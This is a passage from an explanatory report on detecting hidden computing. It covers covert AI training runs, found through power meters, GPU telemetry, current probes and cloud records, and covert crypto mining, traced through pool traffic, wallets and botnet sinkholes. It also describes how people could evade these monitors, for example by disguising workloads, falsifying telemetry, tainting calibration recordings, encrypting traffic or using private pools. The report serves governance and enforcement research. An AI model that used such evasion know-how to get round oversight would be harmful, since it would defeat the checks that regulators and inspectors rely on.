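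These disguises make the model learn less from the same amount of text, although the chips run as fast as before. In a small experiment, the strongest disguise required 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result, and the weaker one 267 per cent more. Adjusting the training settings reduced the first figure to 81 per cent. The model had 30 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than Covenant-72B, so the extra compute for a large model could be quite different. If it were similar, hiding would nearly double the compute needed, which would deter a commercial developer, but a government determined to have the model might accept it.

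The method detects a regular rhythm, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads with a similar rhythm, including an unrelated computing job and a service that received requests at regular intervals. A version of the detector that combined several tests misclassified each of them as training in at least 97 per cent of recordings. Batteries or other energy storage between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm. Data centres may install storage to protect the grid, so its presence would not prove an attempt to hide training. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the storage and the chips.

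### Why the meter has to be at a known site

Kimpson and colleagues assume that an inspector has already found the facility and installed a tamper-evident meter there. The inspector also has to calibrate the threshold, ideally using recordings made at the same site while no training is taking place.

Detecting a node from a meter further up the network would be difficult because other customers' load would swamp the signal. In the simulation, power falls by about 30 per cent each time the chips exchange results. For a 20-kilowatt node, that would be 6 kilowatts, or about 0.1 per cent of the load on a 5-megawatt feeder. Putting a fast meter at every business would cause the same base-rate problem. Even at the day-long false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a million businesses would produce about 1,000 false alarms on the first day.

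Fast meters would make more sense as another filter for the 10,098 businesses that the first screening flagged. At the same false-positive rate, they would leave about ten false alarms if refrigeration and other lawful equipment triggered them no more often than the simulated services did. Installing the meters would require the businesses' cooperation or a legal right, and the method would have to work on small nodes.

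Even a trusted meter at a known site gives a poor measure of how much computing takes place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham divide the energy a machine uses into three parts:

total energy = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overhead

The meter records only total energy use, and the same calculation can use more or less energy depending on the data and the machine's settings. On the A100 chips tested, a declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An operator could run the declared work at the low end of that range and use the energy saved for hidden work, without exceeding what honest work might have used. In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 1.16 times the most the chip could do in the declared work's number format, because simpler calculations run faster. For hidden work in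 the format normally used for training, the limit was 0.66.

These are upper limits that may be impossible to reach. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. Further checks could reduce the worst case to 0.059, but one of them requires observing the chip's clock speed from outside, which no inspector can do today. A 16-H100 site that declared lawful work could therefore hide a substantial amount of training even if its electricity bill looked right.

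### Would it work on a small or asynchronous node?

A large cluster's power draw has a strong rhythm because many chips pause together. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the power draw varied by only a few watts in about 370, or 0.4 per cent, compared with the 30 per cent they assume for a large cluster. They did not test a 16-chip node, which lies between these cases. Latif and colleagues measured an eight-chip server, but they recorded its power only once a minute, which is too infrequent to show the rhythm. Chips inside one server also exchange data very quickly, so their pauses may be short. The 96 per cent detection rate therefore does not apply to a node of the size Rahman describes.

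Low-communication training changes the pattern further because nothing keeps separate nodes in step between updates. The chips within each node still work together at every step, which may leave a faint rhythm of about one cycle a second. Kimpson and colleagues exclude runs that abandon synchronous steps from their main results, but their extra tests included one simulated asynchronous run, which different versions of the detector identified in 47 to 100 per cent of recordings. That run still had a rhythm, though a drifting one, and the result is little evidence of whether the detector would find a run spread over many addresses.

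Dispersed training could also create a much slower cycle in power use. If a 16-H100 node fell close to idle during a 70-second pause for updates, like those in the Covenant-72B run, its servers' power draw would drop from about 16 kilowatts to 4. A 15-minute smart-meter reading that included the whole pause would be about 6 per cent lower than one without it. If several nodes paused together, a utility serving them could search for customers whose power use dips at the same time. None of these studies tested the idea, and it would work only if the chips stop training while they communicate. As Rahman notes, a later version of DiLoCo lets them continue training while they exchange updates, which makes better use of the hardware and would also remove the dips.

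## How are hidden miners and mining botnets traced over the internet?

A small mining site that pays its electricity bills is hard to identify from its power use, because a steady load of 20 kilowatts could come from computers or from refrigerators. Its internet traffic is more distinctive. Nearly every small miner has to stay in contact with a mining pool, and the messages they exchange have no other common use. Chinese regulators have used these connections to find mining machines in public institutions. Researchers have used them to estimate what criminals earn from cryptojacking, or mining on other people's computers without their consent.

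### Why a small miner needs a pool

The lone 140 TH/s machine that would have taken 45 years to find a block in March 2023 would take about 136 years at a network hashrate of 1,000 EH/s. Even 18 such machines, the number Thai police found in Pathum Thani, would take more than seven years. A mine with 1,900, like the one in Samut Sakhon, would find a block about every 26 days, so an operator of that size could manage without a pool, but a small miner who wants a regular income needs one.

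Before a pool can divide the winnings, it has to know how much work each member does. Members prove this by sending in shares, which are hashes that miss the network's target but meet an easier one that the pool chooses. Each share is evidence of a known average number of guesses, so a pool can calculate a member's hashrate by counting shares. To receive them at a convenient rate, it sets

share difficulty ≈ machine's hashrate × seconds between shares / 2^32

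A 140 TH/s machine sends its pool about one share every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, if the share difficulty is set to about 326,000. At a network difficulty of 140 trillion, only about one share in 430 million would also be a valid block. The other shares do nothing for Bitcoin, but the machine's owner earns nothing without them.

Most pools and miners communicate through a protocol called Stratum. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) describes how it works. The miner's software opens a connection and sends a login message with an identifier, usually the address of the wallet to be paid, which works like an account number. The pool sends back a job, and the software returns shares until a new job arrives.

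An investigator who can read this traffic learns where the machine is, which pool it mines for and which wallet receives the money. The location comes from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, because the internet provider knows which customer is using it. Pools also see their members' IP addresses, and the Cambridge centre used such pool data to map mining by country.

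### Recognising mining on a network

Pools publish their servers' addresses so that customers can find them, and network operators can check their traffic against a list of these addresses. In the *Guide to Preventing and Controlling Virtual Currency Mining* (2022), a committee of the Guangdong Higher Education Society gives universities in the Chinese province such a list and advises them to block the addresses at their firewalls. It also suggests monitoring DNS, the system that converts names into IP addresses, because a computer normally looks up a pool's name before connecting. To help universities trace an address to a machine afterwards, the committee recommends keeping logs for at least six months, registering network users under their real names and recording the location of each machine found mining.

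A list of known mining pools misses any that nobody has added, and miners can reach a listed pool under a different name. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found 215 alternative names in mining malware. They could still identify the pools by checking which servers the names led to.

Network operators can also inspect the messages themselves, a technique called deep packet inspection. *Detection and Practice of Cryptomining Behavior Based on Deep Packet Inspection*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, describes a system for a Chinese university that examines traffic where the campus network meets the internet. The system compares the messages with a model of the order in which a mining protocol exchanges them. When they match, it blocks the connection and locates the machine on campus. In *Research on the Behavior Monitoring of Virtual Currency Mining Trojan*, Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2022), from China's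 telecoms research academy and other institutes, combined protocol recognition with lists of known mining servers and applied the result to live traffic. Recognising the protocol can reveal a pool that is missing from every list, provided the messages are not encrypted.

Both techniques should raise far fewer false alarms than screening meter data, because a cold store has no reason to exchange Stratum messages with a mining pool. But a connection to a pool doesn't show whether the computer's owner knows about the mining.

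### Processor use and cloud bills

Owners can also check their own computers. Renmin University of China (2021) told staff and students to suspect mining if a computer's processor was more than 90 per cent busy and its logs showed many outgoing connections. The Guangdong committee also recommends checking graphics chips, unfamiliar programs and scheduled tasks.

High processor use is weak evidence by itself, particularly at a university, where a long scientific calculation looks the same. It is also easy to miss. According to Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, some malware mines only when the computer is idle or slows down when the user opens a monitoring tool, and malware with full control of a computer can falsify the readings. They suggest measuring electricity use from outside, perhaps with smart meters, but a single processor would be much harder to detect this way than the machines in earlier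 cases. If mining added 100 watts, it would use about 72 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with about 2,400 for a modern ASIC miner.

Cloud customers can also detect mining from their bills, because they are charged for any machines that attackers start in their accounts, but this works only once someone reads the bill. *Cryptominers' Anatomy*, a series by the internet delivery and security company Akamai, quotes a 2022 estimate by the security company Sysdig that victims lose about $53 for every dollar the attackers earn. At that ratio, an attacker who made $1,000 would leave the victim with a loss of $53,000. A small company would be alarmed by that, but it could take longer to notice in an account where spending already runs to millions and varies from month to month.

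### Jiangsu's count of mining addresses

In September 2021 eleven Chinese government bodies ordered a nationwide campaign against mining. According to Science and Technology Daily (2022), electricity departments were to look for abnormal consumption, telecoms departments for mining traffic and banks for unusual movements of money, while market regulators checked company registrations.

Jiangsu, a rich coastal province with little of the cheap power that attracts large mines, was among the first to publish results from network monitoring. In early October its communications administration announced that it had found 4,502 IP addresses taking part in mining. Forkast's *China's Jiangsu province works to wipe out covert crypto mining* and Science and Technology Daily both quote the statement. Dividing its totals by the number of addresses gives:

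| Quantity | Reported total | Average per address |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic to mining pools | 136.77 Mbit/s | 30 kbit/s |
| Electricity | 260,000 kWh a day | 58 kWh a day, or 2.4 kW |
| Hashrate | More than 10 PH/s | More than 2.2 TH/s |

At 30 kbit/s, an address would send about 330 megabytes a day. That amount would not stand out in ordinary household traffic, so the regulator must have looked at where the data was going. The average of 2.4 kilowatts is less than one modern ASIC miner draws. However, an address isn't the same as a machine, because a school or company can put hundreds of computers behind one IP address, and an internet provider can change a customer's address over time.

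The hashrate is hard to reconcile with the electricity use. A consumption of 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day is an average of 10.8 megawatts, which at 10 PH/s works out to almost 1,100 J/TH. The old Antminer S9 needs about an eleventh of that, so S9s could produce 10 PH/s with only about 1 megawatt.

The most likely explanation is that the regulator added together hashes from different currencies. It said that the miners were mostly producing Bitcoin and Ether, the currency of Ethereum, and an Ether hash takes far more energy than a Bitcoin hash. Sparkpool, until then the largest Ethereum pool in the world, ran at about 160 TH/s, so Jiangsu's 10,000 TH/s must be nearly all Bitcoin, using a megawatt or less. The other 10 megawatts or so could be GPUs mining Ether and smaller currencies, which would add almost nothing to the hashrate. The Block's *China's escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks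 a new round* (2021) supports this, describing a growing number of small Chinese operations, some in people's homes, that mined with GPUs. The regulator monitored traffic, not electricity meters, so its consumption figure is presumably also an estimate and could be wrong.

On either reading, Jiangsu's miners used little electricity. Bloomberg calculated that they accounted for 0.01 per cent of the province's demand, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021). The Samut Sakhon mine drew more than half as much as the miners at all the addresses the regulator found in Jiangsu. Jiangsu's figure was low partly because many large Chinese mines had closed over the previous few months. But the regulator could count only miners whose connections it recognised.

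About 21 per cent of the addresses, or roughly 945, belonged to government agencies, schools and enterprises. An anonymous blog post, *Jiangsu China Campaigns Against Crypto Mining* (2021), claims that hackers were responsible for the mining at these institutions. The Block and Bloomberg do not mention this, and inspections in neighbouring Zhejiang suggest that hackers could account for only part of the mining.

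### From an address to a building

Internet providers could match the list of addresses to customers, which made visits possible. A miner who used GPUs told The Block that the authorities already knew the addresses of the main pools, so the state-owned providers, China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom, could identify the customers connecting to them. That October, miners circulated a photograph of what appeared to be a government list from Shanghai, with miners' IP addresses, the addresses of their pools and the currency each was believed to be mining. All the miners shown were customers of China Telecom's Shanghai division, and most seemed to be mining Ether. Other miners said in chat groups that their provider had called to ask about mining and then sent staff to inspect.

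Zhejiang published more than Jiangsu about what inspectors found at the end of this process. The province's cyberspace administration started with 4,699 addresses that appeared to be mining and then concentrated on public bodies. Forkast reports the results that the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, China's anti-corruption agency, published that December:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
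| Addresses linked to mining in July 2021 | 4,699 |
| Of these, addresses in public bodies | 183, in 78 bodies |
| Public bodies in the first inspections, in September | 20 |
| Of these 20, bodies that were mining deliberately | 14 |
| All public bodies mining deliberately | 34 |
| All public bodies mining because of malware | 32 |

If all the bodies in the last two rows were among the 78, inspectors confirmed mining at 66, or 85 per cent. That is a far higher rate than electricity screening could achieve on its own. The other 12 were not necessarily false alarms, since a machine could have stopped or moved before inspectors arrived.

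The cases split almost evenly between deliberate mining and infection, and investigators can't distinguish the two from network evidence, because a member of staff who installs mining software and a hacker who installs it remotely produce the same kind of connection. The Guangdong committee therefore tells universities to trace the address first and then establish which kind of mining it is. If the mining is deliberate, the committee recommends keeping the equipment as evidence and informing disciplinary officials. If the computer was infected, it recommends that technicians disconnect it, remove the malware and find out how it got in.

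The investigators stopped 68 machines that were mining 12 currencies, and penalised 48 people, 21 of whom worked for state bodies or the Communist Party. Photographs of the inspections show stacks of GPUs in what look like offices, according to The Block's *China's Zhejiang busts GPU miners earning crypto in government agencies*. The miners' employers were paying for the electricity, so a search for stolen power would have missed the miners.

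The published figures don't fully agree. Forkast's *China's Zhejiang province busts covert crypto mining operations* quotes an earlier statement that counts 184 addresses in 77 bodies, a trivial difference from the later figures. But the earlier statement attributes 119 addresses to the 20 inspected bodies, while the later figure is 36. The two counts can't both describe the same inspections, so it is safer to rely on the number of bodies than on the number of addresses.

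A Sina Finance report, available in a poor machine translation as BTCfans' *More than 300 mining devices seized, state agencies still undermined?* (2021), adds that blocking the suspected addresses would save 148,500 kilowatt-hours a day. Divided among about 300 machines, that is roughly 20 kilowatts each, which is implausible. Divided among all 4,699 addresses, it is 1.3 kilowatts each, which is reasonable for small GPU miners. If the figure covers all the addresses, public bodies did only a small part of the province's mining. They accounted for only 4 per cent of the addresses, but the published accounts concentrate on them rather than on the other 4,516.

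### What miners and pools did next

Chinese regulators also pressured the pools. Sparkpool announced its closure on 27 September 2021, and within weeks several of the largest remaining pools said they would stop serving miners in mainland China. AntPool blocked mainland IP addresses.

This removed the most obvious evidence but did not necessarily stop the machines. The Block tracked where Sparkpool's 160 TH/s went and found that, in about two weeks, its rival F2Pool rose from 75 to more than 165 TH/s, and Ethermine, a European pool, grew by over 15 per cent to more than 185. Together they gained about 114 TH/s, equivalent to roughly 70 per cent of what Sparkpool had lost. Ethereum's total hashrate kept setting records. By then F2Pool officially refused mainland customers, but miners were exchanging advice on disguising their location, and a pool can't enforce such a rule if it receives only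 a disguised address.

In November the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 said it was still detecting an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day across the country, Forkast reports. Jiangsu and Zhejiang had together found about 9,200, or 8 per cent of that, though the two provinces produce more than 16 per cent of China's economic output. The comparison is rough, because the counts come from different months and probably different methods, and there is no reason for mining to be proportional to output. The following March the anti-corruption agency acknowledged that some mining had gone underground, according to Global Times' *China's top anti-corruption agency to keep close watch on virtual currency mining* (2022).

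### Mining in the browser

The 32 infected organizations in Zhejiang were victims of cryptojacking, which takes two main forms. Either malware installs a mining program on the computer, or a web page runs code that mines for as long as the visitor keeps the page open.

A service called Coinhive made the second form popular. SiliconANGLE (2019) reports that it launched in 2017 as an alternative to advertising. Website owners could add its code to their pages and receive Monero, a currency that ordinary processors can mine. It soon appealed to hackers too, because anyone who could alter a website's pages could make its visitors' computers mine.

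Coinhive closed on 8 March 2019 because it was no longer making enough money. Its operators said Monero had lost more than 85 per cent of its value in a year, and their hashrate had fallen by over 50 per cent after the currency last changed its proof-of-work calculation (The Hacker News, 2019). Another change was due the day after the closure.

Researchers never agreed on how common browser mining was. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil list five studies from 2018 that each searched between about 550,000 and 10 million websites and found that between 0.02 and 3.6 per cent of them were mining. The results differ partly because the studies chose different websites and did not all count sites that asked visitors for permission. Estimates of mining income were also uncertain, because researchers had to guess how many people visited each site, how long they stayed and how fast their computers were.

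### Following the wallets

Malware that installs a mining program leaves better evidence of its owner's income, since the program has to specify whom the pool should pay. By 2018 most of the criminals were mining Monero, because ASICs had made Bitcoin mining pointless on ordinary computers. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found that the Bitcoin wallets in the malware they studied had earned less than $5,000 from the pools they could check.

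Monero hides the sender, recipient and amount of each payment, so researchers can't follow the money through its public record as they can with Bitcoin. But many Monero pools let anyone look up a wallet and see how much the pool has paid it. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil used these pages to measure how much criminals earned from hidden mining. They started with about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019 and kept the 1.2 million connected with mining. They examined these files and ran them in an isolated environment to extract the wallets and pools. They then looked up each wallet at the main pools repeatedly over ten months to see how payments changed.

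Many criminals use several wallets, so the researchers grouped samples that shared a wallet, a server or another link into campaigns. They identified 2,235 Monero campaigns, which had together received about 741,000 coins, worth around $58 million when the pools paid them out. The ten largest campaigns received 60 per cent of the coins, and one of them received 22 per cent, while 2,013 of the campaigns had earned less than 100 coins each.

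Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil say that the criminals' 741,000 coins were 4.37 per cent of all Monero in circulation, which fits the roughly 17 million coins that existed in spring 2019. This is a share of all the coins ever issued, not of mining in 2019. Many of the coins date from years when Monero was worth very little. The almost 169,000 coins that the criminals earned at one pool, Dwarfpool, were worth only about $6 each when paid, while their coins from another, MineXMR, were worth about $72 each. The criminals' share of recent mining could be higher or lower than 4.37 per cent.

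The total is probably an underestimate. It excludes pools that don't publish payments, including MinerGate, where the researchers found 4,980 accounts whose earnings they couldn't check. It also excludes malware that nobody had collected or that security software hadn't recognised. The total could be too high if criminals used the same wallets for legitimate mining, but that is unlikely to matter much.

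The method depends on pools publishing their members' earnings. Without those pages, the researchers would have had to guess, as they did for browser mining.

### Counting the machines in a botnet

Payments show how much a campaign earns, but not how many computers it has infected, which researchers can count by a method called sinkholing. Infected computers regularly contact a server for instructions, and if researchers take over the domain names the malware uses, the computers contact them instead. The security company Proofpoint and two partner organisations used this method on Smominru, a botnet, or network of infected computers under one operator's control. They counted more than 526,000 infected Windows machines, most of them probably servers, according to Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators*. The largest numbers were in Russia, India and Taiwan.

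Smominru was earning about 24 Monero a day, or $8,500, according to Threatpost. That is about $3 million a year, but less than two cents a day per computer. A criminal can profit from such small amounts because the victims pay for the hardware and electricity. Each victim might find the loss too small to investigate.

A sinkhole gives an uncertain count of mining machines. It records the computers that contact it, some of which may not be mining, and it can count the same computer twice if that computer's address changes.

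Pools can estimate a botnet's size from the number of IP addresses that connect using its wallet. One pool told Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil that two wallets in the most profitable campaign they found had connected from 5,352 and 8,099 different IP addresses. A wallet in another campaign had connected from over 13,000. These counts also depend on how often addresses change and how many computers share an address.

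### Stopping botnets through the pools

A pool can stop paying a wallet once it is convinced that the wallet belongs to a criminal, so researchers who find such a wallet usually report it. Proofpoint asked MineXMR to ban the Smominru botnet's wallet, and the pool did so after several days. SecurityWeek reports that the botnet's operators registered new domains and started mining to another wallet at the same pool.

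Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil had similar results. In September 2018 they reported wallets from the most profitable campaign to the largest pools, which banned two of the wallets the next month. The operators moved to a pool they had used before, but their income fell considerably. Operators of a second campaign also changed pools after a ban. Some pools refused to act, and MineXMR, one of the more cooperative, banned only wallets with many connections.

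Changes to Monero's proof-of-work calculation seem to have been more disruptive, although Monero's developers made them mainly to keep ASICs out. Operators have to update their mining programs after each change, or their shares are worthless. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil report that 72 per cent of campaigns had stopped receiving payments by the change of April 2018, 89 per cent by October 2018 and 96 per cent by March 2019. Each of the last two changes therefore coincided with the end of about two-thirds of the campaigns that were still active.

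The changes can't be the only cause. More than 60 per cent of campaigns lasted less than a year, and the price of Monero fell steeply during 2018, so many would have ended anyway. The March 2019 figure may also be too high, because the data ended a few weeks later and some operators could have updated their programs after that. An abandoned program can also keep running after it stops earning, using the victim's electricity to produce shares that the pool rejects.

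More recently, Maor Dahan, a researcher at Akamai, disrupted mining botnets without asking anyone's permission. *Cryptominers' Anatomy* (Dahan, 2025) explains that pools protect their servers by automatically banning members whose behaviour looks faulty or abusive. Dahan provoked such a ban on the pool connection of a criminal operation that had been running for six years. Its many infected computers reported through a single intermediate server, whose hashrate fell from 3.3 million hashes per second to zero, cutting off about $26,000 a year. He reduced the whole campaign's annual income from almost $50,000 to $12,000.

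The effect may not last. In a second case, where the infected computers connected directly to the pool, the campaign recovered once Dahan stopped interfering. He argues that a legitimate miner caught by the same technique could easily change settings, while a criminal would have to change them on every infected machine. Someone could still use the technique against legitimate miners, at least for a while.

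### Cloud servers and AI chips

Akamai can see which organisations' mining traffic crosses its network, and it reports a sharp rise in cryptojacking in 2023 that continued in 2024. Universities were among the main targets, which is consistent with the Guangdong committee's warning that teaching and research servers are the worst affected. Among private companies, attackers favoured cloud and hosting businesses. These have a lot of computing power, and the victim is unlikely to notice the heat, noise and electricity use of mining in a data centre.

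Akamai also predicted that attackers would target AI systems, because companies are installing more GPUs and many mining calculations run well on them. The GPUs would be valuable to attackers, although the Merge ended the mining of Ether, the largest currency that people mined on GPUs. Such an attack should be easier for an owner to detect than one on an office computer. The GPUs would be busy when nobody had scheduled a job, a cloud bill would show the hours, and the mining program would still have to contact a pool. If the GPUs were already training a model, the owner might notice only that training had slowed.

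### What private pools and encryption hide

All these methods work best when the pool is public and the connection is direct and unencrypted. Encryption hides the login message and the wallet and prevents deep packet inspection from recognising the protocol. The server's address stays visible, so a list of pool addresses still works. The size and timing of the messages also stay visible. The Guangdong committee advises universities to look for connections at regular intervals and outside working hours, which can be done without reading the messages.

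When infected computers connect to a pool through an intermediate server, the internet provider sees only a connection to an unfamiliar address, and the pool sees one member instead of thousands. The infected computers may not contain the wallet address either, so even someone who captures the malware can't look up its earnings. Only 3 per cent of the Monero campaigns that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil studied used such servers, but among the 15 most profitable the figure was 20 per cent. The most important campaigns may therefore be the hardest to trace. However, this setup makes all the infected computers depend on the same few servers, a weakness that Dahan exploited.

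Private pools are harder to trace because they appear on no public list and publish no payments. However, a small private pool earns irregular income, since it has only its own members' hashrate to find blocks. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil saw few malware samples that used private pools, although criminals recommended them on underground forums. Their study may have missed some, because it relied on collected malware and matched it partly by its contact with known pools. *Under the Dark* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) examines the use of stealthy pools and points out that bans on mining have made pools a prime target for regulators. Successful action against public pools gives miners more reason to use hidden ones.

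## Would network and device monitoring recognise AI training?

Most of what gave miners away on the internet came from their use of public pools, which they could avoid only by giving up a steady income. A developer training a private model does not need a public pool, so those signs do not exist for training. Monitoring works much better for someone who controls the machines or can attach instruments to them, but a developer hiding a training run has no reason to grant that access.

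### Mining traffic and training traffic

Investigators recognised miners by the Stratum protocol and the published addresses of pools. A private training run has neither. Its developer chooses the software at both ends of every connection, can encrypt all the traffic, and needs to share the nodes' addresses only with the other nodes.

There are no mining payments to follow either, because training itself earns nothing. The developer pays for rent, electricity and staff like any other business.

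Training sends far more data than mining. Rahman estimates that a dispersed run of more than 10^25 FLOP would need less than 40 Mbit/s at each node. At that rate a node would transfer 432 gigabytes a day, about 1,300 times as much as the average mining address in Jiangsu, which used 30 kbit/s. He compares this with the average American household connection, which can download at 310 Mbit/s and upload at 57. This comparison makes the traffic look less conspicuous than it would be, because households reach those speeds only for short periods. A home connection that carried 40 Mbit/s continuously would move about 13 terabytes a month, which an internet provider could easily notice. In a commercial unit, the same amount of traffic could come from security cameras or backups.

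Sending less data is possible but expensive. Rahman's simulation gives the cheapest hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP at different connection speeds:

| Connection at each node | Nodes | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |
| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | $119 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | $31 million |
| 300 Mbit/s | 23 | $19 million |
| 1,000 Mbit/s | 16 | $13 million |

A government could therefore make dispersed training much more expensive by capping connection speeds, but only if the cap were far below the speeds ordinary customers have now. At China's average speeds, with uploads at 47 Mbit/s, the run would still cost only $34 million. Rahman considers such a cap politically unrealistic, and there are too many broadband customers to audit.

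### Why more traffic is not easier to recognise

Jiangsu's miners were identified by where they sent their data, even though they sent very little. Training produces much more traffic, but it consists of compressed numbers that, once encrypted, look like any other large file going to an unfamiliar address.

The transfers can also be infrequent. Kryś and colleagues report that INTELLECT-1, a model trained on GPUs on different continents, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, or about 38 times a day. A typical mining machine submits thousands of shares a day. Many backup programs also send large files at regular intervals. Kryś and colleagues add that developers could lengthen the interval further, which would make any pattern harder to recognise.

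Researchers have learned a lot from the size and timing of encrypted messages. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unauthorised AI use in companies, cites a benchmark in which software identified the language model behind encrypted traffic with 97.7 per cent balanced accuracy. However, the benchmark covers the use of AI models rather than their training, and the software needs examples of each service's traffic to learn from. An agency could run its own dispersed training to generate examples, but it could not know whether the traffic from a secret run would resemble them.

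The closest test with training traffic is small. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, studied federated learning, in which several computers share updates but keep their data private. They tried to tell which of two types of model the computers were training, using only the size, direction and timing of messages. On a test set of only 23 recordings, their best program made no mistakes and two others made one each, an accuracy of about 95.7 per cent. All the "computers" were programs running on a single PC. The study shows that training traffic can have a recognisable pattern, but it did not test whether that pattern could be found among the traffic of a city or a country.

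Rahman concludes that evaders appear to have the advantage, though he calls for more research, and he considers traffic monitoring likely to be ineffective. The evidence supports him for searches that start with no suspects. Traffic records could be more useful after inspectors have found one node, because they may show which addresses it exchanged data with. Rahman warns that a careful developer could still make the other nodes difficult to trace.

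### Recognising training from the chip's own readings

Owners can look for mining on their own machines, sometimes using measurements that the hardware already makes. In 2019 Gangwal and colleagues trained software to recognise covert mining from a processor's performance counters, which record how its parts are used. They predicted that miners could escape detection by mining more slowly, but would earn less.

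*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites that work and applies a similar idea to AI. Nvidia GPUs report nine basic readings, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. The researchers recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference (models answering requests or doing similar work) and 185 were other tasks, including 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, the researchers disguised what the chip was doing.

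Their classifier is a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that each vote on whether a 30-second recording shows training. It classified 98.2 per cent of recordings correctly, catching 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagging 3.1 per cent of the other recordings. When the researchers left out all data from one type of GPU and tested the classifier on that type, it still recognised at least 99.8 per cent of undisguised work.

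To test the classifier's robustness, they alternated between inventing disguises and retraining it to recognise them, for five rounds. This produced 20 families of disguise. For each family, they trained the classifier on the other 19 and tested it on that one. Accuracy averaged 92.2 per cent, and was at least 99.6 per cent when the AI training used several GPUs together, as any large run would.

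The disguises were hardest to detect in the last round, when the simulated evader could study the classifier's inner workings. Some initially evaded detection up to 94 per cent of the time. After retraining on other disguises from that round, the classifier detected those it had not seen between 43 and 87 per cent of the time, depending on the disguise. The only one it missed more than half the time adjusts a small set of parameters added to an existing model, so it is of little use for training a large model from scratch.

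Rahman and Tajdari argue that some signs of training are unavoidable. A chip must do about three times as much computing to learn from a piece of text as to process it without learning. But a chip that processes three times as much text without learning would use a similar amount of energy, so energy use alone cannot distinguish the two. The classifier also relies on how the readings change over time.

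Splitting a run over many sites should make little difference to this method, since the chips within each node still train together between updates. However, software on the machine reports the readings, so an owner who controls that software can falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say that preventing this requires chips with tamper-resistant readings, a signed connection to the inspector and protected monitoring software. Falsifying the readings is harder for a customer who only rents the machine, because the cloud company can take them itself.

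### Measuring the chip from outside

An inspector could monitor a GPU without relying on the owner's software by clamping a current probe around its power cable. Researchers had already used magnetic leakage from GPUs to detect cryptojacking. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe on one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other tasks. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power draw when the chip updated the model's parameters.

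They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the classifier on each disguise after leaving that disguise out of its training. It detected at least 99 per cent of recordings for three of them and 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth, another form of small adjustment to an existing model. Adding a rule to detect the parameter update raised the rate for the fourth disguise to at least 98 per cent.

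A classifier of this kind has to learn what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) takes the opposite approach. The operator declares what the chip will do, the inspector records examples of that work, and a program flags anything that looks different. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of recordings that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. In a day of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held for every chip, a 16-chip site would produce about 44 false alarms a day, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

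The larger problem is that the operator can tamper with the recordings used to set the alarm threshold. Kimpson found that mixing 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of these recordings reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. The monitor raised no alarms on declared work and still recognised undisguised training, so testing it on either would not reveal the fault to an inspector.

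*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a third approach, which measures a chip's timing and memory behaviour without trusting the computer or the chip's built-in counters. These measurements give statistical signs that a GPU is busy, but an inspector needs to know more than that.

### What cloud providers can see

Cloud companies already collect much of the relevant data because they need it to run their business. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) reviewed these companies' privacy policies and interviewed six of them for *Governing Through the Cloud*, while the American executive order on AI was in force. Providers know who the customer claims to be, which chips the customer has rented and for how long. They usually also record power use and traffic between servers, and some record how busy each chip is. They do not normally look at customers' code or data.

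Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider could probably recognise a very large training run from these records. Earlier researchers had classified AI jobs on a university supercomputer with 95 per cent accuracy. But they had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, and a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

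Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with little traffic to the outside internet. A node in a dispersed run has few chips and regularly exchanges data with other sites. A compute provider looking for the signs of a large run would miss it, but one that knew about dispersed training could treat a busy group of chips with steady outside traffic as suspicious. An internet provider usually cannot do this, because it does not know that its customer is running chips.

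### Finding a run split between several jobs

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure. In banking, "structuring" means dividing a payment into smaller ones to avoid a reporting rule. A developer could similarly divide training into small jobs, run either one after another or at the same time while exchanging updates.

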